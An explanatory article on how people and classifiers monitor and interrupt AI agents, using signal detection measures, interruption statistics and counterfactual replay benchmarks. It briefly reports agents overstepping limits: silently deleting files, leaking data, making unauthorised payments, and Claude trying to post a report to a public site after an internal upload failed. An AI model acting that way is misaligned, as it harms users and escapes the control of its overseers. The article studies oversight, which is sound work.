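# Warranted and Unwarranted Interruptions of AI Agents

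## What can go right or wrong when a person watches an AI agent work?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside software or sending messages to other agents. Such systems are usually built around a large language model. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent told to fix a failing test may read a dozen files, edit two of them, run the test, find that something else has broken and edit again before anyone types another word. People often watch such work, and they can err by stopping an agent that was doing fine or by leaving alone one that was about to do damage.

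A run is one continuous stretch of an agent's work on a task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of steps, each marked 1 if the person steps in and 0 if not. The study recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on websites together with an agent, and these runs were short, about nine steps on the standard tasks. Coding work goes on for longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging. A session is the whole exchange between a programmer and an agent, and is the closest equivalent to a run in such logs. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls (single actions, such as a file edit or a command), or about 13 prompts per session and 9 actions per prompt.

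An interruption is a person's act of stopping, refusing or redirecting an agent before it has finished. The monitor is whoever watches the run and may interrupt it. This is usually the user, who wants the task done and has to police the agent at the same time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) regard this double role as a large part of the difficulty of monitoring. They note that agents may, without being asked, silently delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised payments. Checking the finished product will not catch all of this, since a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over.

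### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

Under the first arrangement, the agent stops before an action, such as running a command, and shows the user a permission prompt to allow or refuse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long worked this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback, known as approval fatigue: people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because users would also approve 97% if 3% of the requested commands were bad and they refused exactly those.

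Under the second arrangement, the agent acts without asking, and the user watches the output and steps in when something looks wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 57% of whom said they work this way. People seem to move towards it with practice. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers (a turn is what the agent does between one user message and the next). Anthropic attributes this to people having more reason to step in later when they no longer vet each action in advance. It adds that experienced users may be setting harder tasks, so the rise does not prove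 that they have become better at spotting trouble.

An approval prompt requires an answer, so a log can hold a yes or a no for every request. When the user only watches, the log is the same whether they read every line and found nothing wrong or left the room. Even a recorded yes may not show that the user checked the action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

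A model can also watch an agent work. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have run with an automated classifier by default. It checks each tool call and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

### Four outcomes

At any moment, an AI agent may or may not be going wrong, and the monitor may or may not interrupt, which gives four possible outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Signal detection theory developed around radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check the output of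 AI systems for errors and unfairness. The theory measures how well a monitor can tell trouble from normal work (sensitivity, or d′) separately from how much evidence the monitor wants before objecting (the criterion, or c). Both are calculated from how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

| Outcome | The agent was | The monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | going wrong | interrupted | A shopper asked for shoes under $100. The agent is about to order a $160 pair, and the shopper stops it. |
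| False alarm | going well | interrupted | A developer sees the agent deleting a folder and stops it. The folder held only temporary files that nobody needed. |
| Miss | going wrong | did nothing | The agent asks to run a command that will wipe a database still in use. The developer clicks "approve". |
| Correct pass | going well | did nothing | The agent enters a meeting in the calendar for Monday at two, as asked, while the user reads something else. |

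In real cases, it is often easy to tell whether an interruption is warranted. A participant in the study by Guo and colleagues saw the agent choose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others watched an agent repeat a useless action and took over for a few steps to break the loop. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it.

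Other interruptions are harder to classify. Guo and colleagues also found people stopping the agent before any mistake because the task had gone wrong on an earlier attempt. Some of those stops may have prevented an error, and others may have ended a run that would have succeeded. Users also interrupt for reasons other than suspecting a mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, covers users who add to, revise or withdraw a request while the agent is working. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, in 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. If an interruption counts as a false alarm whenever the agent was on course to do what it had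 been asked, then a user who changes the requirements during a sound run has raised one, though nobody would call it a mistake. What should count as "going wrong" depends on the standard, such as the final result, the safety of a single action or the user's own wishes.

### A thousand runs

Suppose a developer supervises 1,000 runs of a coding agent. Without interruption, 200 would fail and 800 would succeed. The developer interrupts 100 runs, 60 that would have failed and 40 that would have succeeded. The example assumes we know how each run would have ended, which is difficult to find out in practice.

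| | Heading for failure | Heading for success | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 60 hits | 40 false alarms | 100 |
| Left alone | 140 misses | 760 correct passes | 900 |
| All runs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of runs that are going wrong before anyone intervenes: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The hit rate is the share of failing runs that the developer interrupts: 60 of 200, or 30%. The other 70% are misses.
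- The false-alarm rate is the share of succeeding runs that the developer interrupts: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of interruptions that were hits: 60 of 100, or 60%.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of interruptions that were mistaken (40% here), but the two have different denominators. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models acted as overseers, uses the standard definition, so a false-alarm rate of 58% means that the overseers wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations they received. That rate alone doesn't show what share of their rejections were wrong.

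Suppose a developer watches 1,000 agent runs, 200 of which are failing, and stops 100 runs, 60 of them failing. That precision of 60% is three times what random choice would achieve, since 100 runs stopped at random would include about 20 failing ones. But the developer still lets 140 failing runs continue. Overall accuracy is not a helpful measure here, because the developer is right about 820 of the 1,000 runs, and a person who never interrupted would be right about 800.

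Precision also depends on the agent. Let the same developer, with the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, supervise a better agent that fails in only 20 runs out of 1,000. The developer now stops 6 of the 20 failing runs and 49 of the 980 good ones, and precision drops from 60% to 11%. In general:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

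As agents improve, then, a monitor whose eye and caution stay the same will stop a growing proportion of runs for nothing.

The base rate is harder to obtain than the formula suggests, because it depends on what would have happened without the interruption. Baumann and colleagues had a language model score each session for success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. They then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that, in one of the most common patterns, the user had ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. The interruption may have caused the low score in these cases, so a team that counts low-scoring sessions as agent failures could get the base rate wrong.

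### The runs that nobody stopped

Now suppose that the developer's team keeps records only of the 100 interrupted runs. It can count 60 hits and 40 false alarms, and it can work out the precision. It cannot work out the hit rate, because the failing runs that the developer missed are all among the 900 that the team threw away. Any number of failures could be hiding there:

| Failing runs among the 900 left alone | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
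|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 100% (60 of 60) | 4.3% (40 of 940) |
| 140 | 20% | 30% (60 of 200) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| 540 | 60% | 10% (60 of 600) | 10% (40 of 400) |

All three rows have the same interrupted runs and the same precision, 60%. In the top row, the developer catches every failure. In the bottom row, the developer stops one in ten failing runs and one in ten good runs, which is no better than choosing runs at random. The precision there is 60% only because the agent fails 60% of the time.

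Any study that starts from interruptions has the same gap, including Anthropic's list of reasons. Its half a million interruptions contain no misses, because a miss is a case where nobody interrupted. The list also doesn't separate hits from false alarms, since it records why users interrupted but not whether the agent would have gone wrong. Estimating misses requires examining runs that nobody stopped.

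### Actions, turns and whole runs

The example counts whole runs. Counting single actions or turns gives quite different figures, and a small interruption rate per turn can go with a large rate per session. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. If every session had 13 turns and each turn carried an independent 4.5% chance of interruption, about 45% of sessions would contain at least one. The true share may be quite different, because real interruptions probably cluster and sessions vary greatly in length.

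The unit also affects what counts as an interruption. Users in that collection pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These responses are not interruptions if the unit is the turn, because the agent had already finished its turn, but many of them are if the unit is the whole run, because the user redirected the agent before the task was done. Interruptions and pushback together followed 50.2% of prompts.

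Published figures count interruptions per prompt, plan, session or turn. Users refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. At the payroll software company Gusto, the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though the share of all actions blocked would be far smaller. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, whereas in the company's data on its wider user base, more experienced users interrupt more often per turn. These two findings do not conflict, because they cover different people and use different denominators.

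The same event can also get a different label depending on whether we count by action or by run. Suppose an agent has misread its instructions and will deliver something useless, and the developer stops it over a harmless command to list some files. That is a false alarm by action but a hit by run. If an agent makes its fatal mistake at the ninth action and the developer steps in at the thirtieth, that is also a hit by run, but a miss by action because the developer let the ninth action through. For the same reason, the 30% hit rate in the example cannot be compared with the results of Anthropic's test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command at a permission prompt. That test measured how often people refuse a bad command, and a person could refuse every one and still let most failing runs continue to the end.

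## When does an interruption count as needed?

In one session from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled, a developer asked an agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The developer interrupted it and resent the request word for word.

Whether an interruption was needed depends on the standard used. Under an outcome standard, it was needed if the run would otherwise have failed or done harm. Under an evidence standard, it was needed if a careful person would have stopped the agent based on what was visible at the time, however the run would have ended. Under a preference standard, it was needed if the agent was doing something the user did not want, even if it was doing it well. Under a net-benefit standard, it was needed if stopping was worth more than letting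 the agent finish.

### The README case under each standard

The log can't show how the README run would have ended, because the first attempt stops at the interruption. The agent may have been installing the project to check that the instructions worked, and might then have written a good file. Or it may have misread the request, and would have left the developer with new software on the machine and an unchanged README.

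Researchers who apply the outcome standard therefore need some way to let the run continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of models that supervise other models, tells the supervisor that breaking a run that would have succeeded counts against it, as does allowing a mistake. Some cases are then easy to judge. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent answered a question correctly at once, then gave a wrong answer after a model critic objected three times.

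Letting the run continue once may not show whether an interruption was needed, because the same starting point can lead to different endings. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested this in simulated environments by copying the environment at a checkpoint, forcing each permitted intervention in turn, letting the agent carry on, and labelling the intervention with the best score as the right one. Across three rounds of labelling, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 checkpoints (48%). Some of those changes were probably between options of nearly equal value, so a choice between only stopping and continuing might be more stable. Still, a single continuation is weak evidence that an interruption was needed, and it is safer to estimate the chance of failure from several.

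The evidence standard avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the run ends. The developer had asked for a change to a text file and saw commands that could alter the machine. A careful person would probably have stopped the agent, or at least asked why it was installing things. If the agent had first explained that it wanted to check the installation steps, the case for stopping it would have been much weaker.

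But careful people can disagree about what the evidence shows. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge a coding agent's next action before the agent carries it out. For the training data, a language model following human guidelines marked points where someone should step in, using a record of what happened next. Human auditors rejected 25.3% of these proposed interventions. The finished monitor receives only the task, the history and the proposed action.

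Judged by the user's preferences, almost any interruption counts as needed, since people rarely stop an agent that is doing what they want. The README interruption counts because the developer repeated the same request, so the goal had not changed, and evidently did not want the installation. The standard is useful only if it refers to what users would want if they understood what the agent was doing. A developer who learned that the agent was checking the README's own instructions might have let it continue.

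The cost standard requires a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the run is going wrong, *W* the loss that stopping a bad run would prevent, and *G* the loss from stopping a good one. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as:

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *W*)

Suppose that stopping a good README run wastes one minute, while letting a bad one continue wastes ten, because the developer must wait and then remove the unwanted software. Stopping the agent then saves time on average if the chance that the run is bad exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the developer should stop it even when it is 90% likely to have a good reason. If stopping would instead throw away an hour of good work to save the same ten minutes, the threshold rises to 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. If the agent is about to wipe a database that would take two working days to rebuild, the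 threshold for a one-minute interruption falls to about 0.1%.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives similar advice in words: organisations that deploy agents should set intervention thresholds that suit their context and risk tolerance and are proportionate to the severity of the anomaly. The formula depends on accurate estimates, though, and a user may care more about losing a minute of their own time than about a customer's loss.

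### Where the standards disagree

In the examples below, a user stops an agent just before the event described.

| What the agent was doing | Outcome | Evidence | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder without checking its contents, which turn out to be worthless | Not needed | Needed | Needed, if the user expects such checks | Needed, if the folder might have held anything valuable |
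| Releasing a tested update as instructed, minutes before an outside server fails and ruins the release | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Building a web page that scrolls without end, when the user had asked for "pagination" and meant numbered pages | Depends on whether success means working code or the page the user meant | Needed, if the user's meaning was clear from the project | Needed | Needed, if the user stops it early |
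| Working slowly towards a correct fix that the user could make in a minute | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

A single outcome is a poor test of a monitor's judgement, as the careless deletion and the unlucky release show. Under the outcome standard, a person who makes a good decision by stopping the deletion gets a false alarm, while a person who makes a bad one by stopping the release on a whim gets a hit. This matters less over many runs. If agents delete 1,000 unchecked folders, some will hold something important, and the outcome standard will show that stopping such deletions prevents losses. The evidence standard is therefore the fairer way to judge one decision, while outcomes over many runs can show whether a habit of interrupting is useful. They can also be used to correct the evidence standard, since a warning sign that rarely precedes a failure is not a good reason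 to stop.

The scrolling page example is based on a pattern that Tang, Chen and colleagues found in 20,574 coding sessions (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or pushed back against an agent. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and written faulty code in 18% (an episode could have several labels). In 44% of the misreadings, the developer's request had left out something important. Even when an agent fills such a gap competently, the user may still need to stop it.

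How many of these episodes count as "going wrong" depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Tang and colleagues found that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of them. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. Nearly every complaint in the collection would be a false alarm if the standard were lasting harm, but well over a third would be justified if it were following instructions. The severity figures are rough, since the model agreed with expert labels only 64% of the time, but even large errors would leave hard-to-reverse damage a small part of what developers complain about. The low figure also doesn't show that agents are safe when nobody watches, because some of these developers may have stepped in before the damage was done.

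### What users stop agents for

The most extensive list of reasons for interrupting an agent comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. A model assigned the reasons, and nobody asked the users. Staff then merged some groups and edited their names, but privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. The right-hand column, which is not Anthropic's, applies the outcome standard to each group.

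| Reason for interrupting | Share | Can the outcome standard settle whether it was needed? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Usually, by finding out whether the agent would have failed without the message |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Partly: a run that hangs never finishes, but a slow run may succeed |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | No, because the user had already got what they needed |
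| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying | 7% | No, because the agent need not have been going wrong |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% | No, because the run could succeed at the old task and fail at the new one |

The groups add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. The outcome standard can apply to at most 49% of the interruptions, those in the top two groups, and to only some of the slow or excessive runs. It does not suit another 19%, and the remaining 32% have no published reason.

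Changed requirements need a different test, and *When Users Change Their Mind* shows one way to build it. The benchmark records a web agent completing a task, replays the run up to a chosen fraction of its length, inserts a new user message and lets the agent continue. The agent has to satisfy the updated request, so the interruption does not imply that its earlier work was wrong.

Anthropic's list does not give danger as a separate reason, though some dangerous actions may fall under corrections or in the unlisted third. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers said they intervene when an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, and 35% when it is about to modify files it should not touch. More said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction (65%), has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or has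 changed more than they asked (51%). These are percentages of developers, not of interruptions, so a reason many developers gave could still rarely lead to an interruption. But both sources suggest that users mostly step in to keep the work on course. The outcome standard works poorly for overcomplicated approaches, because the code may pass every test and still be a burden to maintain.

The two large collections of sessions have similar interruption rates. In Anthropic's data, newcomers interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%. In SWE-chat, users interrupt 4.5% of turns, ranging from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. This similarity is only rough support, because about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

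Users in SWE-chat interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts, but that share is not the agents' error rate. The label "correction" covers both users who point out an agent's factual mistake and users who change direction, so the README developer and a developer with a new idea could both receive it. The label is also uncertain because the model that assigned it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

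Users also interrupt before the agent has changed anything. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended at the step where the agent leaves its planning mode to start work, though that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Such a stop is hard to judge by its outcome, since the plan might have worked, but it is easy to defend because the user has read the plan and there is no code to undo.

### Do experienced users interrupt better?

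Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. A higher interruption rate is consistent with this but does not show it. The interruption rate is the hit rate times the base rate (the share of turns that need an interruption), plus the false-alarm rate times the share of turns that are going well. An increase in the hit rate, the base rate or the false-alarm rate can raise it. The invented figures below show three ways a newcomer's rate could rise from 5% of turns to 9%.

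| Monitor | Turns going wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Turns interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 10% | 32% | 2% | 5% | 64% |
| Better at spotting trouble | 10% | 72% | 2% | 9% | 80% |
| No better at spotting trouble, but quicker to object | 10% | 47% | 4.8% | 9% | 52% |
| Same as the newcomer, with harder tasks | 23% | 32% | 2% | 9% | 83% |

Only one of these users has better judgement. Precision does not show which one either, because it is highest for the user who has learned nothing and only sets harder tasks.

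Anthropic's other explanations are that experienced users set harder tasks and no longer vet each action in advance. Neither requires a change in judgement. Part of the shift may also come from the product's default settings, which push new users towards approval.

Turns may also differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If more experienced Claude Code users also have longer turns, they have more chances to interrupt in each one. Interrupting 5% of 5-action turns works out to 1 interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of 12-action turns works out to 0.75, so experienced users could be interrupting less often per action. This is only a possibility,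 because expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code.

Other studies give little reason to equate practice with judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, whether people resolved defects in an agent's work was associated with their self-reported Python skill but had no detectable association with their experience with agentic tools. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices supervising robots stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until closer to the point of failure and gave the robot time to recover. That study measured when people stepped in, not how often, and robots are very different from coding agents, but the finding makes it hard to treat restraint as a beginner's fault. Similarly, interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell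 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though better models could explain both changes.

Knowledge of the subject is more strongly linked to good results. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The comparison held the type of work, its estimated value and the month constant. But Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A person who makes good corrections would therefore look more expert partly because of those corrections. The study also did not report how often people at each level interrupted.

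## How can we know what the agent would have done if left alone?

Once a person stops an agent, nobody sees how the run would have ended. Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Every run has two possible results, Y(1) with the interruption and Y(0) without it, and each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the interruption on that run is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe directly because only one of the two results happens. When somebody stops a run, the missing result is Y(0). It depends on the counterfactual continuation, which is what the agent would have done from that point if nobody had stepped in.

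| If left alone, Y(0) | If interrupted, Y(1) | Effect | The interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Success | +1 | Rescued the run |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | Picked out a bad run without saving it |
| Success | Failure | −1 | Ruined a good run |
| Success | Success | 0 | Was unnecessary but did no damage |

Under the outcome standard, we need only the first column to tell whether an interruption was a hit or a false alarm, but we need both columns to tell whether it did any good.

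Comparing interrupted runs with the rest does not show how the interrupted runs would have ended if left alone, because people choose which runs to interrupt. The developer in the first section stopped 100 of 1,000 runs, 60 of which were heading for failure. Suppose each stop came with a correction, and the corrections saved 30 of those 60 runs and spoiled none of the other 40. Then 70% of the interrupted runs succeed, against 84% of the runs left alone (760 of 900). The interruptions seem to lower the success rate by 14 percentage points, though they raised it from 40% to 70% in the interrupted runs.

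A team could avoid this bias by randomly choosing whether each attempted interruption takes effect, but that would be unacceptable when the agent is about to wipe a database. Running the same tasks with and without a monitor is safer and shows the monitor's average effect, but not whether a particular stop was needed. To judge that, researchers have to reconstruct, or at least estimate, what the agent would have done next.

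### Going back and letting the agent continue

Replay means restoring the state before a chosen step and letting the agent continue from there. *ReplayRCA* uses it to score models that supervise other models; no people took part. The supervised agents, called workers, do back-office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries, applying a product recall and correcting stock records. At the end, a program compares the refunds, cancellations, e-mails and stock levels with the correct ones, to the cent. The test of one intervention goes as follows:

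1. A worker does a task, and the software records every action and its result.
2. The software starts the task afresh and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step, checking that every result matches the recording byte for byte.
3. It carries out the supervisor's replacement action in place of the worker's own.
4. The same worker, with the same settings, sees the result and carries on alone until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The software does this five times and counts the successes.
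5. The software returns to the same step, carries out the worker's original action, and again lets the worker continue five times. This is the placebo.
6. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate in step 4 minus the success rate in step 5.

In one 44-step run, a worker paid a customer compensation but sent an e-mail that failed the check. Several models examined the finished run and each proposed a fix. Most rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in five of five continuations. With the original e-mail, it had succeeded in one of five, so the fix scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the worker failed all five times. With the original amount, it had succeeded in three of five, so this fix scored −60.

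The recorded run failed, but replaying the worker's own action at step 42 led to success in three of five continuations. Y(0) is therefore better treated as a probability, and the recorded ending as a single draw from it. Even five draws give only a rough estimate. If all five continuations fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 45%, and it takes about 20 straight failures to lower that upper limit to 14%. Averages over many runs are less sensitive to the number of continuations. In *ReplayRCA*, scoring with one continuation instead of five changed a model's overall score by only 3.2 points on average.

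### Why the placebo matters

When the researchers replayed the worker's own action at randomly chosen steps of failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have credited those successes to a supervisor that changed nothing.

The same thing happens with coding agents, and it can also make a harmless intervention look harmful. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) restored 223 failed runs of a small open model, Qwen3-Coder, to a point just before the agent first edited the project's source code. With no new guidance, 9 then succeeded. With a repair plan written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 79 did. They also resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten of these failed with the plan, but ten also failed without it, so the failures with the plan don't show that its advice did damage.

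The coding agent in that study gave different results after a restart even though it ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. Either the restored state differed slightly from the original or the model did not behave identically. A placebo controls for both problems as long as they affect the two sets of continuations equally.

### Choosing runs that have an answer

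If a run left alone would succeed about half the time, it makes little sense to call an interruption a hit or a false alarm. *ReplayRCA* therefore filters its runs before testing any supervisor. A failure becomes a candidate only if the worker fails the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts. The software then replays the worker's own action five times from the first point where a supervisor could have stepped in. A failed run stays in the set if at most 20% of those replays succeed, and a successful run stays if at least 80% do.

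Of 143 candidates, 103 passed (62 of 78 failures and 41 of 65 successes). So more than a third of the recorded successes were too unreliable to use as examples of runs that were going well. A study that accepted every recorded outcome would have counted interruptions of those runs as false alarms.

The filter also shows what may happen as agents improve. The researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, by running 210 first attempts at 70 tasks. Only three tasks produced repeated failures, and the worker succeeded in 60% to 80% of the replays of each. Bad luck played a large part in these failures, and a supervisor could hardly have known in advance that the runs would fail.

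Because of the filtering, the results describe unusually clear cases. The researchers also left out runs that ended because the worker had used up its steps, reasoning that a single correction cannot repair inefficiency. But people often interrupt agents for being inefficient, as Anthropic's list shows.

### Finding the bad run without saving it

In the live test, five models supervised 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had originally failed and 25 had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and either allowed the action or replaced it with another. It could intervene only once per run and was not told how the run would end. The benchmark deducted 5 points for each intervention.

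| Supervisor | Failing runs it interrupted | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Effect on succeeding runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 | +19.7 |
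| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 | +18.1 |

The effects are percentage points of success gained over the placebo, before the deduction for interventions. The net score averages over all 87 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained an average of 30.6 points on 62 runs and nothing on the other 25, which averages 21.8 over all the runs, and the deduction for its 65 interventions reduced that by 3.7.

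These supervisors scored well on the usual measures, with hit rates between 95% and 100% and false-alarm rates mostly of 12% or less. But the supervisor with a perfect hit rate and only three false alarms came last, because interrupting a failing run did not guarantee that the worker would then succeed. Hits and false alarms alone would not distinguish GPT-6.1 Sol from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although DeepSeek did about 13 points better on the failing runs.

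Part of the explanation is that GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earlier than the others, on average about 31% of the way through the run. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something, such as an order or a policy document, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. After reading the right document, the worker still makes the later decision itself and can make the same mistake. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the complete records of the same runs and told it they had failed, its corrections were worth 45.2 points, 14.5 more than its live ones. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear gap, so this may be a weakness of one model rather than a general difference between explaining a failure and preventing it.

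Some runs also contained more mistakes than a single correction could fix. In the after-the-fact test, 13 models tried to repair the 62 failures. When the only faults were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail, the corrections gained 73.5 points on average. When the run had three or more kinds of fault, they gained 13.4. The best model, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points over all the runs, though none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. For five of the runs, no model ever made a successful repair. Interrupting such a run counts as a hit for the supervisor, but the worker will still fail unless somebody corrects it again.

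False alarms did almost no harm here, but the harm depends on what an interruption involves. The supervisor replaced one action, usually with a refund or an e-mail of its own, and the worker then finished the job. A person who stops a coding agent and redirects it may discard far more work. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, as 3 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Precision was also inflated because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna's precision was 89% (62 of 70 interventions), but the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given 44% if only 20% of the runs had been failing.

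All the failing runs came from three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 successful ones came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, so a supervisor might have learned to recognise the writing style of an unreliable worker. A supervisor relying on style should raise more false alarms on the weaker workers' successes than on Qwen's. To check this, the researchers added six more of the weaker workers' successes for four of the supervisors. They found false alarms in 8% of the weaker workers' successes and 18% of Qwen's, so the supervisors did not seem to be relying on style.

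It is hard to say how much of this would hold for people. The supervisor models examined every irreversible action, an average of 17 per run, which a user half-watching a screen would not do. But they could not send the worker a message, while a person can usually explain in one sentence what is wrong. The workers were small models in a single simulated company, and one of them accounted for 41 of the 62 failures. The individual scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

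### When the restored run is not the same run

The simulated retailer is easy to restore because all its data sits in one place and every tool gives the same result each time. Elsewhere it can be hard to tell whether a restoration has worked. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

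The snapshot contained the environment's data but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 copies matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other had not revealed the fault because every copy was wrong in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare an unaltered replay with the original run and publish how often the two agree. The fault did not change the final result in any of the 24 cases, and nobody has measured whether differences this small alter what a real agent does.

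What a snapshot has to contain depends on the task. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses simulated physics puzzles that often count as solved only after objects have stayed in contact for a while. A snapshot that restored the objects' positions but not the time they had already spent touching would give the agent a different puzzle.

The agent is harder to restore than its surroundings. Companies update the models they serve over the internet, so a replay a few months later may show what a different agent would have done. Researchers can keep a copy of a model if its weights are published, as they are for 66% of the failures in *ReplayRCA*. With a hosted model, they can only compare how often each outcome occurs over repeated continuations with and without the interruption, and they should run both sets at about the same time.

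### Judging from the record alone

Most logs do not come with an environment that can be restored. Hindsight labelling needs only the log. A reader who knows what happened next judges whether somebody should have stepped in earlier. Zhao and colleagues used this method to build SWE-Intervene, the training data for their coding monitor, HiSentinel. It contains 6,923 moments just before an agent acted, about a third of them from SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each one as a point to allow the action, redirect the agent or pause it to ask the user something.

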